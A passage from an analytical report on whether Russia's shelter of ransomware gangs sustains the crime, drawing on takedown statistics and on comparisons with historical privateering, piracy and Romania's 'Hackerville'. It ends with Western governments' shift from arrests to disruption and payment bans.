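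The 2017 study's appendix quotes posts from a hackers' forum that help explain why cooperation might matter. One member pointed out that investigators could not obtain connection records if the attack passed through an uncooperative country. Other members assumed that no police force would bother with a victim abroad. Many of the posts seem to come from beginners, including one who had stolen someone's gaming account, so they are a poor guide to how professional gangs think.

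Neither study can show how much ransomware would remain if Russia enforced the law. Russia never joined the convention, so the data show only what willing countries achieved by helping one another. DDoS attacks are also much simpler than ransomware attacks. Someone with a network of hijacked computers can launch one in minutes and might give up at the first sign of danger. A ransomware gang may spend weeks inside a company's network for a chance of earning millions, so it has more reason to accept the risk or find a way around it.

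Many more countries have since joined the convention, but ransomware has also grown. It might have grown faster without the convention, but nobody has repeated the study for ransomware. Even by the most favourable estimate from 2004–2008, almost a third of the attacks remained.

### Cybercrime in countries that make arrests

Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young English speakers, is the best-known counterexample to the reservoir argument. Many of its members are in the United States and Britain. They often get into a company by phoning its help desk and pretending to be an employee who has lost a password. Chainalysis attributes the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer to the group. The attack caused long outages and reduced the company's market value by hundreds of millions of pounds.

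Scattered Spider's members have no state shelter. In July 2025 Britain's National Crime Agency arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer and two other retailers. The next month an American court sentenced Noah Urban, a Scattered Spider member from Florida, to ten years in prison. An earlier group of this kind, Lapsus$, broke into large technology companies. British police arrested several teenagers over Lapsus$ in March 2022, and Scattered Spider became active the same year.

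Young people in rich countries with effective police therefore keep taking up extortion, though not always alone. American agencies reported in 2023 that Scattered Spider had used ransomware from ALPHV, a Russian-speaking group. Scattered Spider's members had no state shelter, but ALPHV's may have had it. Without ALPHV's ransomware, Scattered Spider could still have stolen data and threatened to publish it.

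Criminals outside Russia can also get ransomware without a Russian partner. Between January and September 2025, Recorded Future identified 236 new variants, most of them based on leaked code from older programs such as LockBit. Few of the people behind these variants have the skill or reputation of a large gang. But arresting every ransomware developer in Russia would not remove the leaked code from circulation.

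Insecure software and careless security let criminals in. The Gentlemen started with about 14,700 firewalls they had already broken into, mostly through one known flaw, according to Check Point Research. The average price of access to a victim's network also fell, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the monitoring company Darkweb IQ, which Chainalysis quotes. It attributes the fall partly to automation and AI-assisted tools. The best access, such as full control of a large company's network, still costs much more.

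Better software would not stop every attack. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, reports that software flaws are no longer the most common way in, after three years in first place. Scattered Spider deceives help-desk staff by telephone, which callers can do from any country.

Gangs also need a way to collect the money. A bank would probably question a transfer of several million dollars to a stranger in St. Petersburg, but a victim can send cryptocurrency there within minutes. These payments are not fully anonymous, and Chainalysis makes its estimates by tracing them. The criminals still have to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and state shelter helps them do that too. The cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex operated in Russia for six years before the police raided it.

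Lastly, ransomware depends on victims who pay. Chainalysis estimated that only 28% of victims did so in 2025, the lowest rate it has recorded. Their payments still totaled more than $820 million, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in a year. A gang that buys access for a few hundred dollars can profit even if many victims refuse to pay.

### A simple model of entry and removal

A model with invented numbers helps show what arrests can and cannot do. Suppose 20 new ransomware groups form every year and police remove a fixed share of the existing ones. The number of groups stops changing when police remove 20 a year, which happens when the number of groups equals 20 divided by the share removed.

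| New groups a year | Share of existing groups removed each year | Number that persists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One tenth | 200 |
| 20 | Half | 40 |
| 20 | All | 20 |
| 10 | Half | 20 |
| 0 | Half | 0 |

If the police removed half of the groups each year instead of a tenth, the number would fall from 200 to 120 after one year, then to 80 and 60, and eventually to about 40. Even if they removed every existing group each year, the 20 newest would remain, so the number would reach zero only if new groups stopped forming.

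In this model, shelter could explain the difference between 40 groups and 200, but it could explain why the number never reaches zero only if it also explained why new groups form. According to the reservoir argument, it does, at least in part, because experienced criminals who remain free can start again under another name.

The origin of The Gentlemen supports this. Its founder, known online as Hastalamuerte, was a Qilin affiliate who left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The group had no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026, when it ranked third in the world. The founder had also worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa, and no arrest had interrupted his career. Counting groups hides this continuity, because one person can leave several groups and start several more.

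Real groups come and go much faster than in the example. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Check Point Research saw 14 groups disappear and 21 new names appear, leaving 71 active. If these counts are consistent, there had been 64 groups, and 22% of them disappeared in three months. If 21 new names kept appearing each quarter and 22% of groups kept disappearing, the number would settle at about 96.

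The next count, in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), was 93 groups. This is close to 96, but the model predicts only about 76 after one quarter. Either many more groups started that spring or some of the missing ones returned, so the rate of entry is evidently less steady than the model assumes.

Police were also far from the only reason groups disappeared. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* (2025) names seven that seem to have left the business that spring, including RansomHub. A RansomHub member blamed an attack by a rival, DragonForce. The websites of another group, Devman, had gone offline by early February 2026, soon after its alleged operator, Oleg Nefedov, appeared on Interpol's wanted list. Publicity may have forced him to stop, or at least to change the group's name.

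### What happened after the takedowns?

The years from 2021 to 2026 allow a rough test, because police attacked the gangs' infrastructure much more often towards the end of the period while Russia still left most of the leaders alone.

| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid | Victims named by gangs | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Somewhat more than in 2025 | No figure | No comparable figure | Colonial Pipeline attack, US–Russian talks |
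| 2022 | About 40% less than in 2021, by an early estimate | 78.9% | No comparable figure | REvil arrests, invasion of Ukraine |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% | No comparable figure | Qakbot takedown |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | About 5,300 | LockBit takedown, start of Operation Endgame |
| 2025 | At least $820 million | 28.8% | Nearly 8,000 | Further rounds of Endgame |
| 2026 | No figure yet | No figure yet | 7,091 in nine months | Record number of groups |

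The payment figures come from Chainalysis. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares 2025 with 2021. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, gives the victim count for 2025 and reports a 50% rise, which implies the figure for 2024. The 2026 total is the sum of Check Point's quarterly counts.

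Payments fell by about 29% in 2024, the year of the LockBit takedown. Reports that banks and other financial companies sent to the US Treasury also show payments falling in 2024, after rising by 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

Ransomware revenue has probably been flat since 2024, and the reported fall in 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, then raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million for the same reason, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

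The takedowns may well have caused some of the fall in 2024. LockBit lost its infrastructure, and ALPHV's operators shut down their programme and disappeared with money they owed affiliates. Recorded Future judges that newer groups could not match the scale of either. But victims were also becoming less willing to pay. Arete, which helps victims of attacks, told Chainalysis that better backups and security software let more of them refuse. In August 2024 Hunters International, a ransomware group, complained that payments had dropped significantly, and it switched to stealing data without locking it.

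The number of victims did not fall. Gangs named 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024, when police took over LockBit's site. In the middle of that year they named an average of 420 a month, or about 1,260 a quarter, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). By the third quarter of 2025, the average was 535 a month, or about 1,600 a quarter. A year later, the quarterly total reached a record 2,830, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

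Operation Endgame did not stop new programmes from forming either. Recorded Future counted at least 21 that openly advertised for affiliates between May 2024, when the operation began, and September 2025. It gives no count for an equal period before the operation, so the figure does not show that new programmes formed more often. Long-established groups advertised less openly, apparently because they feared undercover police and researchers.

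Other measures of entry rose. The same researchers found 34 new extortion sites in the last eight months of 2024 (about four a month) and 60 in the first nine months of 2025 (nearly seven a month). New ransomware variants rose from 24 a month to 26.

Check Point's researchers saw the market consolidating in early 2026, when the ten largest groups accounted for 71% of victims. Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* that their share had fallen below half by the third quarter. Because the trend reversed so quickly, it is risky to draw conclusions from any single quarter. A large programme may be easier for police to infiltrate than dozens of small ones, so breaking up the market could make later takedowns less effective.

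Victim counts are also unreliable. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256 victims, while Check Point counted 4,261. For the third quarter, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech counted 2,627, which was also a record but somewhat below Check Point's total. Some gangs invent victims or copy them from other gangs. About 90% of the victims listed by a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 had already appeared on other gangs' sites.

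Even so, the increase is probably too large to be an illusion. Nershi and Grossman found 4,194 victims for the three years to May 2022, fewer than Check Point counted in the first half of 2026. Better monitoring explains some of the difference. But many of the new victims are small companies, so damage may not have risen in proportion to the number of victims.

The location of LockBit's recent victims suggests that police pressure also moves crime to other countries. The US share fell from more than half to about 21% in early 2026, while Italy, Brazil and Turkey became more prominent. The group may be avoiding the country whose police pursued it hardest, as attackers seem to have done in the DDoS study. Check Point could not rule out a simpler explanation, that LockBit had recruited affiliates from different places.

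These trends don't show the effect of shelter on its own, because Russia's policy hardly changed. Shelter cannot explain why payments fell in 2024 or why victims multiplied afterwards, but it could explain why there was so much ransomware throughout. The only real interruption in shelter was Russia's brief cooperation in early 2022, which ended too soon to show much.

### Necessary, sufficient or contributing?

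Cybercrime in general can clearly survive without state shelter. Scattered Spider's members live in countries that arrest them, and the World Cybercrime Index ranks the United States and Britain among the main sources of cybercrime.

The claim is more plausible for large ransomware programmes that last for years. Their leaders need time to build a reputation, keep affiliates loyal and negotiate with hundreds of victims, and a leader whom police can arrest may not get that time. Most of the identified leaders of the largest programmes are Russian. But the evidence cannot settle the question, because there has never been a time when leaders everywhere faced arrest. If they did, the large programmes might disappear, or smaller and more careful ones might replace them.

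The payment figures suggest that shelter is not enough by itself to keep ransomware going. The share of victims who pay has fallen sharply since 2022, and total payments are well below their 2023 level, although Khoroshev and many others remained free. If nearly all victims refused to pay, a gang could live safely in Russia and still go out of business. Some of its members would probably turn to other crimes, such as bank fraud, so cybercrime would continue even if ransomware ended.

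The case for shelter as a contributing cause is much stronger. A criminal who stays free can rebuild after a takedown, train others and wait for attention to fade, as LockBit and Lumma show. The DDoS study found that attacks fell where countries cooperated fully, but not where they held back. Shelter also strengthens some of the rival causes, since exchanges in Russia have helped gangs cash out their ransoms.

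Nobody knows how much ransomware would disappear without shelter. In the model's terms, arrests in Russia would raise the rate of removal and probably reduce entry, because fewer experienced criminals would be free to start again. That could greatly reduce ransomware. Eradicating it would also require newcomers in every other country to stop trying, and they have little reason to stop while companies remain easy to break into and more than a quarter of victims pay.

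## Has a crime that states sheltered ever been brought to an end?

Cybercriminals have always had somewhere safe to live, so this section looks to robbery at sea to see what happens when states stop sheltering a crime. European governments licensed or tolerated such robbery for more than 600 years before they gave it up. Romania, whose fraudsters once robbed Americans with little to fear, is a smaller and more recent case.

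### Privateers and pirates

A privateer was a privately owned ship that a government licensed to attack enemy shipping in wartime. Its crew and investors kept most of what it captured. A pirate did much the same without a licence. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) traces the English practice to Henry III, who offered the first licences in 1243 in return for half the profits.

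Licensing privateers gave rulers a navy they did not have to pay for. In the American War of Independence, about 700 licensed privateers fought alongside about 100 ships of the official navy, according to the Cato Institute. MountainRunner's *Book Review* notes that towns such as Salem, Massachusetts, came to depend on the income. Unlicensed pirates could be useful too, because they sold stolen goods cheaply to colonial merchants. As long as the pirates robbed foreigners and the government escaped retaliation, it could only gain.

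Privateering also had drawbacks. Sailors preferred privateers to the Royal Navy because the food was better and they got a larger share of the loot. When a war ended, many crews kept robbing ships without a licence.

Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* argues that the state's monopoly on violence across borders is a modern invention. According to a review of the book, Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), mercenaries, pirates and armed trading companies were an accepted part of international life until about 1900. Mabee's *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* (2009) objects that Thomson separates state from private violence too neatly for a time when kings treated their countries almost as personal estates. Mabee credits the decline of private violence to stronger navies, the growth of trade between empires, and capitalism. Mabee's criticism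 of Thomson is also relevant to Russia, where an FSB officer who sells protection uses public powers for private gain.

### How pirates lost their protectors

In the 1690s, English pirates began to cost England more than they brought in. After Henry Avery robbed a Mughal pilgrim ship, the emperor threatened to shut down English, French and Dutch trade in India unless the Europeans paid for the losses and protected the pilgrims (Egloff 2018, *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors*). The East India Company, which ran England's trade there, lobbied London to act. It also wanted more power over other English traders, and the fight against piracy was a good argument for it.

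William Kidd was caught in the change of policy. In 1695 the government had licensed him to attack French ships and pirates, and powerful politicians had invested in his voyage. But he seized the Quedah Merchant, whose cargo belonged to a merchant close to the Mughal court. The East India Company pressed for his prosecution, his backers abandoned him, and he was hanged in London as a pirate. Egloff points out that captains who exceeded their licences often went unpunished if they had robbed a rival country's merchants. England enforced its laws about as selectively as Russia does now.

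The government then had to deal with the colonies, where many pirates found protection. Colonial courts were too close to the pirates and London was too far away to hold the trials, so in the early 18th century the government sent English judges to try pirates in the colonies. It also replaced governors with men willing to fight pirates, offered pardons, and sent the navy against pirate bases. European states increasingly accepted that any of them could punish a pirate. When the French hanged the English captain Edward Lowe in Martinique, Britain did not intervene.

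These measures did not end piracy. *Of Hackers and Privateers* (Vostoupal and Uhlířová, 2024) argues that it survived the mass hangings of the 1720s because states could not keep up the effort or reach the safe havens. The paper credits the later success to the Royal Navy, which had ships to spare after the Napoleonic Wars and blockaded the pirates' anchorages. The corsairs of North Africa, who had lived partly on tribute from foreign governments, lost their main strongholds when France colonised them in the 1830s.

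Britain kept licensing its own raiders while it fought pirates. In 1744 George II even pardoned prisoners who volunteered to serve on privateers.

### The Declaration of Paris

By the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy and a huge merchant fleet, so it had more to lose from privateering than any other country. Prime Minister Palmerston wrote in April 1856 that the practice was "most inconvenient to the Power which has the largest number of merchant men".

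Britain also had something to trade for a ban on privateering. During the Crimean War it had let neutral ships carry enemy goods, and it doubted that it could ever withdraw the concession. At the peace congress in Paris, Britain accepted this as a permanent right, as France wanted, and in return France agreed to abolish privateering. About 55 states joined the resulting declaration. They closed their ports to privateers, who would now have to take every captured ship home to sell it.

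The United States stayed out because it had a small navy and planned to arm its merchant ships in a war. During the Civil War, the Northern states asked about joining so that they could stop Southern privateers, but by then it was too late to bind the South. According to Crawford, the United States reversed its position only under President Kennedy, when it joined a 1958 convention on the high seas.

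Historians disagree about how much the ban achieved. Vostoupal and Uhlířová call it largely declaratory, because professional navies and falling profits had already made privateers obsolete. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* argues that privateering was not outdated and was central to American plans for a war with Britain. Both can be right, because Britain and France had not used privateers since the Napoleonic Wars and gave up little, while the closed ports made privateering much harder for countries that still wanted it.

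Privateering ended. Piracy shrank a great deal but came back in places where no government could police the coast. Mabee, for example, mentions the hijacking of an oil tanker in the Gulf of Aden in 2008. In epidemiologists' terms, governments eliminated piracy from many waters but never eradicated it worldwide.

### Are hackers like pirates?

*Semi-state actors in cybersecurity* (Egloff, 2022) examines companies and criminals that have a special relationship with a state. Egloff's earlier work compares ordinary cybercriminals to pirates, hackers who also serve a state to privateers, and large technology companies to the East India Company. He describes the card thief Roman Seleznev as a pirate with political support and Evgeniy Bogachev of GameOver Zeus as both pirate and privateer. The alleged FSB operation against Yahoo comes closest to true privateering.

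Egloff acknowledges that a king licensed the robbery itself and often took a cut, whereas a modern state may tolerate hackers' crimes in exchange for occasional use of their skills. Most Russian ransomware gangs do not appear to do even occasional work for the state, so they have more in common with the tolerated pirates of the 1690s. A modern version of the 1856 ban might stop intelligence officers from hiring criminals, but it would do little about gangs that the police ignore.

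Another objection, from the political scientist Joseph Nye, is that navies are enormously expensive, while almost anyone can afford to attack a computer. Egloff replies that so many small fishing boats once worked as privateers that Britain had to set a minimum size. That is a fair answer about who could start, but a privateer still needed a coast, a crew and a port, while a ransomware affiliate can buy access to a company's network. If police ever cleared a country of hackers, replacements could appear much faster than new privateers could.

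A second objection is that hackers have no ships to seize. Privateers had to risk their lives outside their haven to rob anyone, but hackers never have to leave theirs, so Vostoupal and Uhlířová think havens protect hackers better than they protected privateers. Captured privateers also had good reason to produce their licences. In 1582 nearly 400 members of a French raiding party were executed because they could not prove they had one. A hacker gains much less by revealing a link to the state, so the link is harder to prove.

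The strongest objection to comparing cybercrime with piracy is about trade. England turned against its pirates because they endangered English trade. Russian gangs avoid Russian companies, and their attacks on American hospitals do not threaten any trade that Moscow depends on.

Egloff rejects the mid-19th century as a model because no country dominates the internet as Britain dominated the sea, and because companies mostly have to protect themselves online. He finds the late 16th and late 17th centuries closer to the present. If he is right, the present corresponds to a time well over a century before the Declaration of Paris. He expects events to move faster this time because knowledge spreads more quickly, but he warns against using history to predict the future.

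He also argues that states find it hard to stop using criminals once they have started, because officials and the criminals both profit from the arrangement. Examples include Salem's income from privateers and the money that officers in Perm and Samara made from hackers.

### Romania's fraud towns

Râmnicu Vâlcea, a Romanian town in the Carpathians, became known as "Hackerville", although the crime there was mainly fraud. Thousands of cybercriminals settled there from the mid-1990s, and 80% of the victims were American, according to DW's *Hacking Hotspot in Romania* (2013). Many sold nonexistent goods in online auctions. The reporter Yudhijit Bhattacharjee told DW that the money lifted the local economy.

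Their protection was local. Oxford University Press (2017) describes fraudsters who worked with people from the same school or neighbourhood, and who paid corrupt officials or relied on influential acquaintances. There is no sign that the Romanian government had any use for them, which made them much easier to give up than Russia's best-connected hackers.

Cooperation with the United States brought training and arrests. The FBI was training 600 Romanian officers, and the cybercrime unit's work led to 500 arrests in 2011, according to Government Technology's *Romanian Town Nicknamed Hackerville*. Romania joined the EU in 2007, after years of pressure to reform its courts and fight corruption. Membership brought it under the European arrest warrant, under which a member state generally can't refuse to send a suspect to another member state for trial just because he is its own citizen.

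The fraud continued, however. In 2019 a senior Romanian police inspector told Business Reporter that the country's cybercriminals still preferred victims in the United States and Western Europe (*Harnessing the talent of ‘Hackerville’ for good*). Romania ranked sixth in the World Cybercrime Index in 2021. In June 2025 Romanian and German authorities took down a group that had hijacked 405 online sellers' accounts and taken more than €400,000 for goods that never arrived, according to Eurojust's *Large-scale fraud using trusted online seller accounts uncovered* (2025). This was a new form of the old auction fraud. In February 2026 Hackread reported that Catalin Dragomir, a Romanian extradited to the United States, had admitted hacking an Oregon government office and selling access to its network.

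Romania therefore shows that shelter can end within a couple of decades, and that crime can outlast it. It is unclear how much the crime shrank, because no consistent count covers the years before and after shelter ended. Arrest numbers are a poor substitute, since they rise when police work harder. Better jobs may also have drawn some people away from crime. For example, Madalin Dumitru, who grew up in Râmnicu Vâlcea, runs a security company that often hires former criminal hackers.

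### What would have to change in Russia?

The two histories suggest five conditions that helped to end shelter. Not all of them were present every time.

| Condition | At sea | Romania | Russia in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime hurts the host country | Threats to English trade in India | Probably, through its foreign relations | Only when gangs rob Russians |
| The government controls local protectors | New governors and judges | More arrests and pressure for reform | Some officers jailed, but the trade continues |
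| The state has its own professionals | Navies replaced privateers | Not relevant | Yes, but it has also recruited criminals |
| Outsiders can reach the haven or its markets | Blockades, conquest, closed ports | Joint police work | Servers and some money, but seldom people |
| The host gets something in return | Neutral shipping rights | EU membership and police training | No deal in sight |

In 2015, Egloff expected Russia to take more interest in a crackdown if hackers attacked its own companies more often. The arrests of suspected DataSuckers and Vasya Grek members in the autumn of 2026 fit that forecast, but the police could keep making such arrests for years without acting against a gang that attacks only foreigners.

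For that to change, foreign victims would need a way to make sheltering criminals harmful to Moscow's interests, as the Mughal emperor did for London. Western governments have already restricted much of their trade with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, so they have less trade left to threaten to cut off. They could offer to lift some restrictions, but any such deal would probably depend far more on the war than on ransomware.

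Moscow can replace officials who protect cybercriminals. It jailed Tambiev and Tsaregorodtsev, much as London removed governors who would not fight pirates. But London was trying to end piracy, and there is no sign that Moscow wants to end attacks on foreigners. The raids in Cambodia and Myanmar are similarly limited because they have mostly spared the criminals' patrons.

Professional state hackers would make less difference than the naval comparison suggests. Russia already has them, such as the GRU's Sandworm unit. Hiring more might reduce its need to recruit someone like Alexsey Belan, the hacker in the Yahoo case, but it would not give the police a reason to arrest an ordinary gang that the state has never used.

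Force is not a realistic option against a nuclear power, and Egloff rejects empire as a solution. Closing markets is more promising. Foreign authorities can seize servers and press cryptocurrency exchanges to refuse stolen money, somewhat as the signatories of the 1856 Declaration of Paris closed their ports to privateers. But a ransom can reach an exchange in Moscow within minutes, without having to get past enemy warships as a privateer's prize did on its way home.

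The remaining option is a bargain between states. Vostoupal and Uhlířová suggest that Western states might start using hackers in the same way, until the damage persuades every government to accept limits. There is little historical support for this idea. European states raided one another's shipping for centuries before agreeing to stop, and by then the strongest of them no longer needed privateers.

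## Did the impunity of offenders lead governments to accept cybercrime?

With no deal in sight to end Russia's shelter, Western governments have had to decide what to do about criminals they cannot arrest. On one view, they have come to accept cybercrime. That could mean any of three things:

- They expect attacks to continue.
- They no longer aim to end them.
- They no longer object to the states that shelter the attackers.

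A government can expect attacks and still try to end them, just as it pays for a fire brigade while trying to prevent fires.

### From arrests to disruption

The change in policy is easiest to follow in the United States. The Justice Department began a review of its work against cyber threats in 2021 and published it in July 2022 (US Department of Justice, 2022). Charging and arresting hackers remained a priority, but the department now wanted prosecutors to go ahead with major disruptions, such as seizing servers, even if this alerted suspects and made them harder to arrest in the short term. It also planned to reward work that didn't bring a defendant to court.

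In April 2023, Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, described an operation against the ransomware group Hive. Investigators had secretly watched the group's network for months and given its victims decryption keys. Her officials knew beforehand that the operation would produce no arrests. "In days gone by, that might have been heresy," she said, according to CyberScoop's *To combat cybercrime, US law enforcement increasingly prioritizes disruption*. Investigators and prosecutors were now to have "a bias toward action to disrupt and prevent".

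Officials gave safe havens as one reason. The 2022 review mentioned countries that "turn a blind eye to the crimes". In February of that year, Monaco spoke of criminals who "enjoy safe haven in authoritarian countries" (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*). Elvis Chan, who oversaw the FBI's cyber branch in San Francisco, gave a different reason in April 2023. He said that investigations take a long time and that police can seize servers sooner, which would be true even if every suspect lived in the United States.

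British officials sounded more reluctant. In June 2023 a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked Graeme Biggar, head of the National Crime Agency, whether sanctions on ransomware criminals were useful (*Oral evidence*, 2023). "We prefer to arrest them and put them in prison," he replied, but he thought sanctions were a useful tool "given what is possible". His colleague Rob Jones called them "a slow strangle, not a killer blow". Biggar said everyone agreed that the most important task was to improve the security of potential victims.

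By 2025, Germany's federal police (BKA) were prosecuting offenders, taking their money, disabling their systems and publicly naming them, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that year that finding criminals' systems and taking them offline was "now standard practice".

All of these agencies kept making arrests. In the same month that Monaco spoke about Hive, police in 17 countries arrested 119 people over Genesis Market, a site that sold access to hacked browser sessions. In November 2026 the FBI's director was still boasting about extraditions. Arrests used to be the main result that counted as success, and now they are one of several.

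### How few cybercrimes end in arrest

The best-known American figure comes from the Washington think tank Third Way, whose *To Catch a Hacker* (October 2018) estimated that fewer than 1% of the malicious cyber incidents reported to the federal government each year led to an arrest. The researchers divided arrests by reported incidents, using arrests because the data on indictments and prosecutions were inconsistent. Third Way's *A Roadmap to Strengthen US Cyber Enforcement* puts the rate more precisely, at 3 arrests for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI. Bajak described this as the chance of a successful prosecution, but that chance would be lower because some arrests do not lead to a conviction.

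The ratio can understate how effective the police are, because one arrest may deal with someone responsible for thousands of incidents, and it can overstate it, because many victims never report an attack. The underlying records were also poor. Until 2021 the FBI's main national crime statistics had no proper category for cybercrime, according to the US National Academies.

Britain has no equally simple figure. In 2023 Jones put the number of convictions under the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main law against hacking, in the "low hundreds". When the committee asked about a government estimate that police learn of only 2% to 10% of cybercrimes, Jones thought the true share was near the top of that range. Biggar warned that the estimate probably came from a survey in which many people reported incidents that had done them no harm. He worried more about serious ransomware attacks that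 companies kept quiet about.

Arrest records are also a poor guide to who commits cybercrime. Baines (2023) pointed out in a Gresham College lecture that police mostly pursue suspects within their own borders, so Indian police usually arrest Indians. Offenders abroad are less likely to appear in these records, whether or not their governments protect them.

### Shelter abroad or weak policing at home?

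German police count offences committed from abroad separately, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. In 2024 they recorded 131,391 cybercrimes committed from within Germany and 201,877 from abroad, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. They solved just under a third of the domestic cases.

The Bavarian Interior Ministry (2026) reports a clearance rate of 4.8% for offences committed from abroad in 2025, down from 5.8% the year before. The rate covers all 108,976 offences committed from other countries against people in Bavaria. About three quarters of these involved the internet, and most of those were fraud. The Bavarian and national figures cover different years and somewhat different crimes, but the gap between one case in twenty and one in three is too large to dismiss.

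However, the gap does not measure state shelter, because offenders abroad include fraudsters in the Netherlands as well as those in Russia. German police generally treat a case as solved once they have identified a suspect, even if they cannot arrest him, so Russia's refusal to extradite its citizens does not directly lower the clearance rate. Its refusal to supply evidence might, but so might a slow reply from a friendly country.

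The domestic clearance rate probably overstates how well the police do, since they can hardly tell that an offence was committed inside Germany without knowing something about the offender. Even so, they failed to solve about two thirds of domestic cases. If they had solved the same share of cases involving offenders abroad, most cybercrime would still have gone unsolved.

Separate counting can also make policing look better. In Hamburg, offences from abroad rose by 44.2% in 2025, while the city reported a record clearance rate of 49.1%. The BDK, a German detectives' union, objected that many digital crimes against people in Hamburg no longer appeared fully in the main statistics. The federal police have become more open about offences from abroad, though separate counting might suggest that officials had stopped expecting to solve them. According to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*,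 the federal police have recorded these offences separately since 2020 and first published the absolute numbers for 2024.

British officials described several obstacles that had nothing to do with Russia:

- Prosecutors could rarely charge a foreigner who had attacked Britain from abroad without using British computers. In February 2023 Britain sanctioned seven ransomware suspects for whom it could not issue arrest warrants. American law allowed such charges.
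- Police had no offence they could effectively use against people who stole data or handled stolen data.
- Some hacking offences carried a maximum sentence of two years, but police needed an offence likely to bring at least three before they could use certain covert powers, such as hacking a suspect's phone.
- The National Crime Agency had about 250 people working on cybercrime, with another 300 in regional teams.

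Biggar said the FBI had been "much more successful" than the NCA against ransomware because it had spent more and had better laws. Neither agency could arrest people in Russia, so the difference between them came from choices the US and British governments made.

Staffing was still a problem two years later. MacColl (2025), writing with William Lyne in *Russian Cyber Threats To UK*, doubted that British police could keep up the pressure on Russian-speaking gangs while also pursuing Scattered Spider, a network of young English speakers. Each case against the network's British members requires searches, interviews and large amounts of digital evidence.

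Shelter is probably the main reason the known leaders of Russian ransomware groups remain free. It explains much less of the low arrest rate for cybercrime as a whole, which includes huge numbers of small frauds that victims do not report and police have no time to investigate.

### Have governments given up?

Governments have also come to treat ransomware as a more serious threat. Since June 2021, American federal prosecutors have had to report ransomware cases in the same way as critical national security threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Justice Department’s Evolving Efforts on Ransomware* (2022). The reports bring the cases to senior officials' attention and make it easier to involve the intelligence agencies.

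Britain adopted similar language, but members of Parliament doubted that the government meant it. In December 2023 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned of a "high risk" of a catastrophic ransomware attack at any moment, and complained that Suella Braverman had shown no interest in the subject as home secretary. The Record's *UK government’s ransomware failings leave country ‘exposed and unprepared’* reports that the committee accused the government of an "ostrich strategy" after it replied in March 2024. This is some of the best evidence of official complacency, but the committee blamed British ministers' priorities, not the difficulty of reaching Russian suspects. By December 2026 the government was calling ransomware "a direct threat to our national security" and preparing legislation against it.

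#### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The International Counter Ransomware Initiative is a group of governments and international organisations that cooperate against ransomware. Russia is not a member. In its founding statement, the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2021) promised to act against criminals in members' own territory and to press other countries to do the same, "in order to eliminate safe havens".

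Later statements were less ambitious. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) announced a joint policy that member governments should not pay ransoms, which left private companies free to pay. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024) pledged not to allow havens "within our jurisdictions". A country that already arrests its hackers can easily promise this, and the pledge places no obligation on Russia. According to its *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), the group had 74 members by October 2025 and promised to hold ransomware criminals to account and "deny them safe haven".

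The group was still active in March 2026, when *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026) reported the results of a simulated attack. The group has clearly grown, and its members can help one another trace payments and respond to attacks. But none of its statements offers a way to make Russia arrest anyone.

#### Offensive operations

Police have also begun to use offensive cyber operations, in which they break into criminals' systems to disable them. *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how the FBI, the National Crime Agency and the Australian Federal Police have turned to these operations, partly because convictions of international cybercriminals come "late, if at all". The takedown of LockBit was one such operation.

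By October 2025 Recorded Future saw Western governments moving towards disabling criminals' systems before the criminals could attack. Police and the military have also come to work more closely together. The American review led to the first posting of a Justice Department lawyer to the military's Cyber Command. In June 2023, the commander of Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, was about to join the National Crime Agency.

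RUSI's *Deputising UK Counter-Cybercrime Operations* examines whether Britain could authorise private companies to carry out operations normally reserved for police or intelligence agencies, an idea that recalls privateering. The paper considers the idea because public resources are limited, but does not recommend it.

#### Limits on ransom payments

In 2023 Jones opposed making it a crime for victims to pay a ransom, arguing that this would punish the wrong people. On 3 December 2026 the British government nevertheless announced that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban is meant to remove the criminals' financial incentive. It is not yet law, but the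 government plans to include it in a National Security Bill.

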